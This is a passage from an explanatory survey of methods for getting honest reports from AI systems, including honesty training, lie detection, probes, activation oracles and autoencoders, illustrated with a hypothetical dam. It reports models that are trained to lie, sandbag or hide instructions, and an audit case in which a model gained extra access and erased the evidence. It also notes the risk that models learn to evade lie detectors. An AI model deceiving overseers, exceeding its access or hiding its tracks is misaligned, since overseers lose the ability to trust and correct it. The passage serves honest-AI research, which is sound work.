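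Another prize-winning idea was to penalize answers that jump when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly. For example, a thief might put a false picture in front of a camera, taking half as long on each attempt. At some point, the switch happens between two frames, so the recording misses it. A human simulator's answer then jumps from "stolen" to "safe", while a direct translator's stays the same. But a small change inside the predictor can mean a large change in the world. If the predictor represents the world in sentences, adding the word "not" reverses the meaning of one. An honest answer would then have to jump too, and would be penalized.

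The engineers could also begin with a simple predictor, for which honest translation is easy, and update its reporter in small steps as the predictor improves. According to the Alignment Research Center, many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system made honest early in training will stay honest because lying would require a larger change. This approach fails if the predictor starts representing the world in a completely new way. The reporter then needs a new translation, and adding a human simulator for that part may be easier than learning to translate it honestly.

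These counterexamples rule out a proof that the methods always work, but one of the methods could still help in practice, and experiments are needed to find out.

### Learning from imperfect supervisors

In the weak-to-strong experiments of 2023, researchers trained a strong model on a weaker model's labels, then compared its answers with correct ones they had kept out of its training. Suppose the weaker model gets 60% right and the strong model would get 90% if it trained on correct labels. If the strong model gets 80% after training on the weaker model's labels, it has recovered two thirds of the difference. With an extra training term that favoured its own confident answers, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks, although the model that labelled its training data was only about as good as GPT-2.

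*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test of why this happens, in which the student trained on unlabeled task-related material before the weak supervision. This reliably helped it recover correct answers, which suggests that a model can avoid copying its supervisor's mistakes if the truth is already simpler for it to learn.

The students corrected only some of the mistakes. Harris and colleagues expect systematic errors, like the 200 wrong labels from the jammed gauge, to be the hardest to remove.

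Weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard generalization both rely on training favoring honest answers over answers that only look right to people, even when both fit the training data. The 2023 experiments support this for the models they tested, but people already knew the correct answers, so the experiments give limited evidence about questions people cannot check.

### Rewarding a separate confession

Later experiments tried to train honesty more directly. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), OpenAI trained a model to answer a question and then, when asked, report whether it had followed its instructions. The model got the usual reward for its answer. The report was graded only on its honesty, and that grade didn't affect the reward for the answer.

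Suppose an assistant at the dam skips half of the drain readings but says it checked them all. Under ordinary grading, it might lose the reward by admitting this. If its confession is graded separately for honesty, it can keep whatever reward it earned for the answer and earn more by admitting the omission. OpenAI trained GPT-5-Thinking this way. The model often confessed to lies and omissions in its answers, though the training made its confessions only modestly more honest.

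This removes one incentive to hide a mistake, but people or another model still have to grade the confessions. A grader can check a log to see whether the assistant opened the drain readings, but no log records whether a reporter's "no crack" came from the world model or from a prediction of what the engineers believe. If a grader can't tell which confession is honest, the reporter can get full marks by writing the one the grader expects. The method therefore still depends on honesty about checkable conduct generalizing to conduct that nobody can check.

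That spread is possible, but the *Spilling the Beans* experiments suggest the engineers should grade a confession by what the system knew, which is harder to establish than whether its answer was right.

### Honesty training on unrelated questions

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tested whether general honesty training carries over to particular subjects on which a model lies. They allowed no labels that required understanding of the test subjects, though they did use such knowledge to score the results. Their five settings cover different kinds of concealment:

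| Setting | What the model conceals | Evidence that it had the information |
|---|---|---|
| Harm Pressure | The right multiple-choice answer, when the user plans to misuse it | It answers correctly when someone asks neutrally |
| Password Lock | The solution to a mathematics problem, unless the prompt contains a password | It solves the problem at least 75% of the time with the password |
| Secret Side Constraint | An instruction hidden in a cipher | It obeys such instructions in other replies |
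| Auditing | A trained habit of exploiting flaws in automatic graders | Special prompts can make it reveal the habit |
| MASK | A fact that its assigned role gives it a reason to deny | It states the fact correctly without the pressure |

The first and last settings use Claude Sonnet 3.7 as released. For the other three, researchers trained a model to lie or underperform. The last setting comes from the MASK benchmark by Ren and colleagues.

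To create the honesty data, the researchers generated about 10,000 instructions that make a model deceptive, such as one telling a car adviser to play down dangerous brake faults. In half of the training examples, the model admitted to having such instructions, and in the other half it admitted to a lie it had already told. None of the examples involved the passwords, ciphers or other secrets used in the tests.

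This training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that described a special "honest-only" mode raised it to 65%. To check whether any extra training would make the models lose the ability to lie, the researchers trained other copies on code, ordinary instructions and web text. Honesty training worked clearly better than this other training. More complicated methods, including training a separate honest persona and changing the model's internal signals, did worse than simple training and prompting.

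The best method raised honesty to about 80% or more in the harm, cipher and MASK settings. In the password setting, it recovered 58% of the unlocked model's performance. It did worst in the auditing setting, where honesty training alone reached 36% and prompting 10%. Even there, the model sometimes listed habits it had been trained to have, such as adding chocolate to recipes whether or not it belonged. If people can verify such confessions, simpler methods may be enough. With an honesty prompt, the model gave at least one honest answer in four attempts about as often as the best trained version gave one in a single attempt.

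Wang and colleagues also asked models to identify their own lies. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The original models averaged 0.82 with a simple prompt, even though some had been trained to lie. The best honesty-trained version reached 0.88.

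These results show that honesty can carry over to secrets outside the training set. The cipher setting most resembles the dam case, because an overseer who can't read the cipher doesn't know what the model is hiding. But the researchers wrote the hidden instructions themselves, in a simple code that shifts each letter by 19 places, and they could show that the model used the information it denied having. A human simulator at the dam might never reveal the crack, so the engineers would have no conflicting answers to compare.

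Some of the false answers in these tests may also not have been lies. A model trained to call a dam sound may come to believe that it is, or may learn to say the words without any belief about the dam. The password setting has this weakness. When researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user, it called 77% of its wrong solutions wrong in that role, but also 40% of its correct ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that many models trained to lie fail the test of whether they believe the opposite of what they say, which makes earlier results from lie detectors hard to interpret. They built 13 reasoning models and used the models' written reasoning to verify their hidden beliefs.

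Better detection may not require special training. In a 2026 follow-up by Anthropic, detectors with extra training sometimes barely outperformed models that received only a prompt, and larger models with a prompt often did better. According to the follow-up, a lie detector assesses only what a model asserts, so it can miss what a report leaves out.

Using a detector to grade answers during training may also teach the model to avoid detection instead of becoming honest. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that such training reduced deception when the detector caught a high proportion of lies, the model learned from responses it hadn't generated during that training, and a strong penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. To find out how many lies a detector catches at the dam, the engineers would need examples of lies about hidden cracks, along with the true answers.

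### Telling the model how good its grader is

When people can't give accurate feedback, they may still be able to describe how inaccurate it is. Evaluation-Conditioned Training, a method from Harris and colleagues, adds a description of the grader to each training example. After training, the user asks for an answer that would satisfy an ideal grader. At the dam, the descriptions in training might be "judged from photographs" or "judged from a full instrument survey". The engineers would then ask their question with the description "judged by someone who can see inside the embankment".

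The method is meant to teach the model how each grader's judgement relates to the truth, so that it removes the errors when the label describes an error-free grader. It tries to avoid assuming that a system must match one fixed, fallible evaluator. Harris and colleagues tested it in two small experiments.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political texts written from four biased viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They trained one version with the correct label for each text, one with no labels, and one with shuffled labels. They then asked for unbiased replies to 1,350 unseen pairs of prompts, each pair taking opposite sides of an issue. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the model treated both sides equally.

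| Version | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 82.0% |
| No labels | 49.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 64.8% |

Correct labels prevented nearly half of the damage that the biased texts caused, and the shuffled version shows that the extra words alone weren't responsible. But this experiment had no factual truth to recover. The score depended on another model's judgement, and a closely related model had written the training texts, so Harris and colleagues treat the result as evidence only of the effect's direction.

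The second experiment has definite answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer, which was wrong half the time, and had to say whether the answer was correct. The reward depended on a number s that represented how easily the grader was misled:

| User's answer | Reward for saying "correct" | Reward for saying "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
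| Wrong | s | 1 |

During training, s ranged evenly from 0.5 to 1.5. If the user's answer is wrong, telling the truth earns more than agreeing when s is below 1, and less when s is above 1. A model that isn't given s earns an average of 1 either way, so this basic reward gives it no incentive to check the sum. The labelled version received s as a "suggestibility" level between 33% and 100%. The test used a level of 0%, which never appeared in training.

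The rate of false approvals was 47.9% without labels, 47.6% with shuffled labels and 21.6% with correct labels. Accuracy rose from 51.5% without labels to 73.8% with correct ones. But six of the nine labelled runs learned to follow the label, while the other three stayed about as sycophantic as the original model. The researchers also chose which saved version of each model to use by testing the versions at a level outside the training range, so the results relied on some correct answers from beyond that range.

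The sums were an easier case than the crack because, in half of the training range, the reward already favoured telling the truth about wrong answers. The label only had to extend a pattern the model had been trained on. If no inspector in the training data can detect the crack, no label rewards the right answer about it.

Harris and colleagues discuss two objections. First, the description of an ideal grader may be inaccurate, though they think it is easier to describe feedback accurately than to give feedback that reflects exactly what people want. Second, the model may treat the ideal grader as implausible and give answers suited to the most similar real grader instead. They expect the model to take the description somewhat seriously, but they are uncertain.

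The second objection resembles one the Alignment Research Center made to contest entries that trained a model on a series of increasingly careful evaluators. If the labels carry numbers, the model may learn which real process produced each number. When it is asked about a number too high for any real process, it might treat the number as a labelling mistake and answer on that basis.

At the dam, one system might answer as someone who could see inside the embankment would, and another might predict the conclusion of the best survey engineers could do. Both would match every label in training, so training would again not favor either one. The engineers could test the method by training on photographs and instrument surveys, then asking what a borehole would show and drilling to check. If the answers were right, the engineers would have some reason to trust the method one step beyond its training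 data. But they still could not test its answers about cracks that boreholes also miss.

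## Reading the answer from the model's internal states

The limit that Friedl and colleagues proved applies only to training that depends on behaviour, so the engineers could instead try to read the world model's estimate of the crack from inside the network.

### Activations and probes

A neural network turns each piece of its input into a list of numbers, then changes those numbers in a series of layers. The numbers that come out of a layer are its activations. The numbers learned in training stay fixed afterward, but the activations depend on the input. A language model computes a list of activations, usually thousands of numbers long, for each token at each layer. It predicts the next word from the last token's list at the final layer.

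Developers can record every activation, but the numbers come with no explanation of what they mean. A probe is a separate formula, usually small, that takes activations from one layer and gives an answer without seeing the text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare probing to scanning someone's brain while she considers a claim and inferring from the scan alone whether she believes it.

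Suppose a network has just processed the statement "There is water on the outer face", and its activation has only two numbers, 2 and −1. A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability:

score = 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 0.5 = 2

probability that the statement is true = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 88%

To find the weights, researchers collect activations for many statements they know to be true or false, then adjust the weights until the probe's answers match the known ones. If the probe also works on new statements, the activations contain information about whether those statements are true.

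However, the network may not use that information. If the activations contain the drain readings, a large enough probe could learn to diagnose cracks from them, and the engineers would get the probe's conclusion instead of the world model's. A simple probe is less able to work out the diagnosis itself, but it can miss information the network stores in a more complicated form.

### What would make an internal state a belief

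Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model could have beliefs even if all it does is predict the next word. They say sceptics who deny this confuse what training rewards with how a system earns the reward. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet people often track the truth because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text, though Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that any model does.

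Economists can measure a person's beliefs by offering bets or paying her according to a proper scoring rule, but a language model can't receive money. Researchers can, however, see and edit every activation in the model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that marks statements as true or false, and propose four criteria for calling it a belief. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

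| Criterion | What it requires | A test at the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model should know | Does the probe report that the gate was open on Tuesday, when it was? |
| Coherence | The state is consistent under logic and rephrasing, and also covers combined statements | Do "there is a crack" and "there is no crack" get probabilities that add up to 100%? |
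| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works across subjects | Does a probe trained on questions about gates also work for drains? |
| Use | The model relies on the state to produce its output | If someone edits the state, does the forecast change accordingly? |

Probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained in 2023 show why accuracy isn't enough. They separated true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the statements included "Paris is the capital of France" and none like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had let the probes train on other negated statements. Guessing would score about 50%. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in simple sentences but failed the coherence test.

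There was also some evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the weights that best separate true from false could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this evidence as weak, and think better methods may reveal a common way to read beliefs that the model stores differently.

Use is the hardest criterion to test. If researchers edit a model's activation for "people" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". But the expected effect of editing a belief depends on what the model is doing, since accurate beliefs are useful for deceiving as well as informing. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model advising someone going out in the rain. If researchers edit its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false and it then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella,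 it was probably using that state.

The accuracy criterion has another weakness, which matters most in the dam example. Researchers can only train and test on settled facts, where "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and "believed by most Westerners". Adding negations to a dataset is much easier than removing all the other properties that coincide with truth, so a probe with a perfect score might be detecting what people believe.

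### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Researchers write each question in two versions, one answered "yes" and the other "no", and record the activations for both. They subtract the average activation of each version, so that the probe can't simply detect which answer word it was given. The probe then assigns a probability, p₊ to the "yes" version and p₋ to the "no" version, and training minimises the sum of two terms:

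consistency loss = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))²

confidence loss = (the smaller of p₊ and p₋)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 50% to everything, which would be perfectly consistent. For the question "Was the gate open on Tuesday?", some possible outputs have these losses:

| p₊ ("yes") | p₋ ("no") | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
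|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows give opposite answers, and both have zero loss. A probe could be perfectly consistent and wrong about everything, so people still need some questions with known answers to check whether the probe's answers are right or reversed.

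Reversal is easy to fix, but other properties also give zero loss. Suppose the question is whether the dam has a crack. The world model represents one, but inspectors believe there is none. A probe that reads the world model outputs 1 and 0, while one that reads the inspectors' opinion outputs 0 and 1. A third probe might output 1 and 0 for every question that mentions the left side of the dam, and 0 and 1 for all others. All three have zero loss on every question.

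Farquhar and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023. In one experiment, they added one of two unrelated words to each question, and the probe learned to detect the word. Herrmann and Levinstein also report that contrast-consistent search gives unreliable results on statements rephrased with negations. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answer. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be even or odd. However, coherence is too weak a training signal to single out truth.

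### Models trained to answer wrongly

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained language models to give answers that sometimes differed from their knowledge. The models made systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and answered correctly when "Alice" appeared. The researchers then trained probes on the "Alice" questions and tested them on the "Bob" questions, where a probe that had learned to predict the model's output would repeat the model's errors.

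Probes at the middle layers usually gave the right answer even when the model didn't. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the questions were harder than those in its training set. These results were good evidence that a model can represent the truth separately from what it is about to say, and that a simple probe trained on easy questions can distinguish the two.

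These experiments worked partly because the models had been trained to give correct answers in Alice's name, which rewarded them for computing the truth and putting it in a form they could report. Training can't do the same for the dam's hidden crack, so the world model may represent the crack in a form unlike the one the probe learned to read.

### Activation Oracles

Probes answer one fixed question. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), one language model answers questions in ordinary language about another's activations. The second model, called the target, processes a text, and the researchers copy some of its activations. They give the oracle a prompt with placeholder symbols followed by a question, such as whether a statement is true. Early in the oracle's own computation, they add the copied activation v to its activation h at each placeholder, scaled to the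 same length:

new h = h + |h| × v / |v|

The oracle starts as a copy of the target and learns to interpret the added activations from about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the target's instructions, such as what tone they told it to use
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true
- predicting up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations

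Training is cheap. For a model with eight billion parameters, it took ten hours of computing on a high-end chip.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on secret-keeping models. In one test, they used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internal states. In another, the target followed hidden instructions written in a code, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the earlier method. In two of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracles matched or beat the best method that didn't use internal states, which was to have the model continue a sentence like "The secret is". The researchers wrote two questions for each test and used the one that did better on separate validation prompts.

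In a further test, researchers trained models on biographies of 100 fictional people, then gave them only the sentence "My name is" and a name. The oracles had to state facts about the person, such as their favourite food, from the models' activations. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. When asked directly, the models themselves answered more than 80% of open questions correctly. The oracles had extracted some real knowledge, but asking the model worked much better when it had no reason to hide the answer.

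An oracle can give a right answer without reading a belief. It might reconstruct the target's input text from the activations and then answer from that text, using its own knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies this "text inversion" as a major difficulty in evaluating oracles. Asking about invented people avoids the problem, because an oracle can't work out a fictional person's favourite food from the name alone. If an oracle at the dam reconstructed the gauge readings and reasoned about them as an engineer would, it would be a human simulator, even though its input comes from inside the world model.

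Karvonen and colleagues also found that the oracles often guess wrong and usually answer anyway, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) compared five ways to get a confidence level from four oracles on the secret-word task, with 6,000 samples for each combination. Asking the oracle to write down its confidence gave no useful information. When the researchers could list all the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one directly worked best. For free-text answers, the best-calibrated measure was how often 20 sampled answers agreed, and tuning it took only five known secret words.

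The question about the crack has two possible answers, so the engineers could score both directly. But they would learn only how strongly the oracle favoured "yes", and they could calibrate that score only on hidden cracks they already knew about.

### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

Natural language autoencoders score descriptions of a model's activations without human labels. Anthropic trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The first copy gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original. If the description leaves out important information, the second copy should be unable to recover it.

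Developers already use the method in audits. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes how an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra access to a system and then removed the evidence. Descriptions of its activations characterised this clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. In Claude Opus 4.8's training, descriptions suggested that the model was reasoning about how its work would be graded, although neither its instructions nor its output mentioned grading.

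Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the method can reveal things that a model's answers don't. They gave Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, texts by writers whose age group, historical period or native language they knew. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model identified these traits more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Its activations contained information that the model couldn't reliably report. This test is closer to the dam example than the secret-word test is, because no one had trained the model to hide anything. Here, though, the researchers could score the results against known answers.

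Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the original study of these autoencoders found that they make verifiably false claims about the input text, at a rate that doesn't fall with training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which autoencoders with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well but gave descriptions that differed in plausibility.

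The reward also permits descriptions that leave out the model's conclusions. An autoencoder could repeat the original text word for word, and its partner could compute the activation from that. Bazzani and Mossing found that one version, which took in activations from 12 consecutive positions, copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text into its descriptions, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. They saw no sign that the copying hurt that version's results much. But in all four versions they trained at length, performance on historical periods and mathematical reasoning rose early in training and then declined, while reconstruction kept improving.

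They could reduce false claims by having another model check each description against the text during a short final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vaguer instead of more informative. The checker could judge only claims about the text, so it neither rewarded nor penalized claims about the model's internal state. In the dam example, it could correct a misquoted gauge reading, but not a false claim that the world model had ruled out a crack.

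Bazzani and Mossing also tried to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. To get the ground truth, they removed the hint and checked whether the answer changed. Results stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped much. In another study they cite, several ways of reading activations, including autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting the effects of changing a prompt. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done if the prompt had been different.

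### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) uses another method that needs no labels. It measures which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. For a given layer, the researchers calculate how tiny changes to the activation would affect the final layer. They average this over a thousand texts to get a matrix, J. They then multiply a new activation by J and convert the result into word scores, which gives a ranked list of words. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a matrix.

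When a model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" at the middle layers, though the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the part of the activation for "spider" with the part for "ant" and left the rest unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These results are direct evidence of use, the criterion that Herrmann and Levinstein found hardest to test.

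Gurnee and colleagues also split each representation of a hidden step into the part that corresponds to a few lens words and the remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed 61% of the answers. Swapping the remainder changed 28%, and this fell to 6% when they held the lens part fixed. A concept's representation may therefore be spread across an activation while reasoning depends mostly on a small part of it.

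But the lens doesn't show everything a model uses. The researchers gave a model text with lines of a certain width and asked it to continue. The model broke its lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties made no difference. When they asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. The same swap then changed its answer to 65. In another test, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answers to questions about a Spanish passage, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Anthropic says a model that can't use the representations the lens shows still speaks fluently and recalls simple facts, but loses its more advanced abilities.

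A world model might similarly use a crack to predict drain flow without "crack" appearing in the lens, so an empty reading would not mean that the dam was sound. If the engineers asked about the crack, the concept might appear. But the lens may then show the answer the model has learned to give, which for a human simulator would be "sound". The standard lens also covers only concepts that a single token can express, so it would have trouble with any property of wet clay that people haven't named.

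Training can also change what the lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Words such as "honest" then appeared in the lens even when nobody interrupted, and the model's behaviour improved. When the researchers removed those representations, most of the improvement disappeared. This is encouraging for training honesty, but it also suggests that training a reporter on inspectors' answers could fill these representations with what inspectors would say.

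### Whether looking inside removes the ambiguity

A system's activations may contain both the world model's estimate of the crack and a prediction of the inspectors' opinion, so a reader of those activations could select the estimate. But somebody has to train or check the reader, and if they use only cases where the inspectors are right, the labels fit both the estimate and the prediction and can't show which one the reader selects.

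Suppose one number in the activation is 1 if the world model represents a crack and −1 if it doesn't. A second number is 3 if it predicts that inspectors will believe there is a crack and −3 if it predicts they won't. Engineers train a probe on embankments where the inspectors were right, so the two numbers always have the same sign. If the weights start at zero, gradient descent gives the second number three times as much weight, because its values are three times as large. The weights might be 0.3 and 0.9:

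- Crack that inspectors can see: 0.3 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.0, or a 95% probability of a crack
- Crack that nobody can see: 0.3 × 1 + 0.9 × (−3) = −2.4, or an 8% probability of a crack

The probe has full access to the world model's estimate, but its output mostly reflects the inspectors' opinion, only because the network represents that opinion more strongly. If the network represented the estimate more strongly, the same training would produce an accurate probe. The engineers couldn't tell from the training score whether the probe was accurate or mostly reflected the inspectors' opinion.

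Internal access still makes the problem easier, because a probe with two weights cannot learn a separate exception for each kind of mistake, as a reporter can. If the engineers add embankments to the training data where they know the inspectors were wrong, training will shift the probe's weight to the first number, and a few well-chosen disagreements may be enough. An Activation Oracle loses much of this advantage because it is a whole language model, and can learn exceptions or do its own reasoning.

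The disagreements rule out only the opinions that proved wrong. A probe could still fit every label by reading the network's prediction of what a drilling survey would find.

Contrast-consistent search, autoencoders and the Jacobian lens don't train on labels about truth, but each relies on an assumption instead. Contrast-consistent search assumes that truth is the property that stays consistent under negation. Autoencoders assume that a description good enough to rebuild an activation will be true. The Jacobian lens assumes that the concepts a model is ready to output include the ones it relies on. Researchers found exceptions to each assumption by using cases where they knew the answer.

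### Telling a belief from a prediction of human opinion

The most useful evidence would come from editing the state that the reader relies on and observing what else changes. A crack affects water, while an inspector's opinion affects reports. Suppose the world model gives an embankment a 10% chance of a crack. It also predicts an 85% chance that the drain flow will rise within the hour if there is a crack and 10% if there isn't, so its overall forecast of a rise is 17.5%. The engineers change the state from "no" to "yes":

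| Forecast | Before the edit | After, if the state represents the crack | After, if it represents the inspectors' opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain flow rises within the hour | 17.5% | 85% | 17.5% |
| Inspectors report a crack today | 2% | 3% | 95% |

The test doesn't require anyone to know whether the embankment has a crack. It would also expose a state that predicts the result of a drilling survey, because changing that prediction shouldn't change the forecast of the water's flow. The forecast has to cover a short period, since inspectors who believed there was a crack would soon lower the reservoir and change the flow.

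The engineers would need to test edits on many embankments, because the swaps by Gurnee and colleagues failed in 30% of cases even with the better models. They would also need to check several consequences of each edit, because editing a state that represents heavy rain could also raise the flow forecast. If an edit changed nothing, the reader might be using a copy of the estimate that the forecast doesn't depend on.

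A second kind of evidence is whether the reader reports the model's mistakes. Researchers could invent a dam with a rock core, train a world model on false records that describe the core as clay, and also tell the model that the townspeople believe it is concrete. A reader that reports the model's belief should answer "clay", one that predicts local opinion should answer "concrete", and one that works out the truth from other evidence should answer "rock". Karvonen and colleagues' fictional biographies already show that a reader can extract invented facts, but that test didn't include anyone with a different opinion.

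Finally, the engineers could drill into the embankments to check for cracks. Suppose they test 40 that inspectors consider sound and find cracks in 10. A predictor of the inspectors' opinion would have identified none of the 10. If the reader had identified nine, with only two false alarms, it would clearly have been reading something other than that opinion. To test whether it was reading the world model's belief, the engineers could train the same kind of reader on the raw gauge records. If that version also identified nine, the first reader might have been working out for itself which dams were cracked, rather than reading the world model's belief.

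These tests are strongest when people understand what a crack would do or can eventually find the crack. If no engineer knows the effects of a kind of failure, nobody can say which forecasts should change after an edit, so the tests are weakest there.

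## The Scientist AI Predictor: a complete design and its safety argument

LawZero's Scientist AI Predictor is meant to give honest answers about things like the hidden crack without anyone having to read its internal states. Its training treats what people write as evidence to explain, not as answers to copy. LawZero released the paper describing it on 2 July 2026. Bengio and colleagues follow the design from raw text to released answer and derive a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous system. The paper specifies what each part must do but leaves some of the algorithms open, including the one that prepares the data.

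### From a false sentence to an answer

The Flat Earth Society claims on a question-and-answer page that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². If that were true, the ground would rise to meet a dropped ball, and gravity would not be needed to explain why things fall. An ordinary language model trained on this page learns to write similar sentences. Bengio and colleagues use the page to show what their system would do instead.

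Before training, a program converts every source into statements that are definitely true or false, a step called contextualization. This produces two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A communication act records that a source said something, along with details such as the date. The flat-earth sentence becomes a record that the society's page made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. The same step handles text that claims nothing, so "Hello!" becomes a record that someone said hello. Most ordinary text becomes communication acts.

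The truth of the claim is now a latent variable. During training, the Predictor has to explain why the society made the claim, and one explanation it must consider is that the Earth really is accelerating upward. This explanation is expressed as a plain statement, the form used in the data only for facts. Nobody labels the statement true or false. The Predictor gives it a probability, and training adjusts that probability according to how well the statement helps to explain all the records together.

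Suppose the Predictor starts with a 50% probability that the Earth is flat. The page barely changes this, because flat-earthers would publish it whether or not they were right. But measurements show that gravity is about 0.5% stronger at the poles than at the equator, which fits a rotating globe but not a single slab of ground accelerating upward. If such measurements are 1,000 times as likely on a globe as on a flat Earth, the probability falls to about 0.1%.

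A hundred more pages making the same claim shouldn't change the probability, as long as the Predictor recognises that they come from one community. If it treated each page as independent evidence, 10% more likely to exist if the claim were true, the probability would climb back to 93%. Contextualization alone therefore doesn't remove popular errors. The Predictor also has to learn why people repeat claims. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that it would. They think many more flat-earth pages would teach the system more about flat-earthers without changing its estimate of the Earth's shape.

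A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that might help answer a question. For the flat-earth page, it might propose that gravity varies with latitude, or that the authors belong to a group with shared false beliefs. It must also always propose the claim itself. The Predictor then estimates the probability that each proposed statement is true.

At the dam, the Explainer might propose that the extra drain water comes from inside the embankment. Suppose the Predictor gives this a 60% chance, and gives a crack a 48% chance if it is true and a 3% chance if it isn't. The probability of a crack is then:

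0.6 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 30%

The system can do this with several sets of statements and average the results. The engineers get the statements as well as the number, so they can see which possibilities the estimate accounts for. Fornasiere and colleagues call the two components the generator and the estimator. They don't require the generator to be neutral, because the estimator evaluates everything the generator proposes. But a one-sided selection of statements might still bias the results of an imperfect estimator.

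Finally, ordinary program code called the scaffold decides whether to release the answer. It asks the Predictor how probable a specified harm, H, is if the answer goes out and if it doesn't. It compares the two as log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

added risk = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold)

Q is the Predictor's probability, and a negative result counts as zero. If the added risk reaches a threshold, α, the scaffold withholds the answer. Telling someone that the Earth is almost certainly not accelerating upward adds no risk, so the system releases its answer of 0.1%. If an answer about a poison would raise the chance of a serious poisoning from 1% to 2%, the added risk would be 0.70, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer.

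### The posterior as a target

The training target is a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating initial probabilities on the evidence:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement, x is any context given with it, and Dₙ is the set of n training records. The prior, P₀, gives the probabilities before any records arrive. It covers a vast range of causal models, which are programs that describe what causes what, and gives shorter ones higher probability.

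Suppose a model in which a blocked pipe causes the drain flow takes 10 bits to write down, and one in which a crack causes it takes 13. The prior probability of the blocked-pipe model is then 2³, or eight, times that of the crack model. If the drain readings are 40 times as likely under the crack model, its posterior probability is five times that of the blocked-pipe model, which works out to 83% if these are the only two models.

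Training minimises a score, J, that must be zero if the Predictor matches the posterior on every question and positive otherwise. Bengio and colleagues list the properties J needs but don't give a formula for it. Nobody can compute such a posterior exactly, so a real Predictor would only approximate it.

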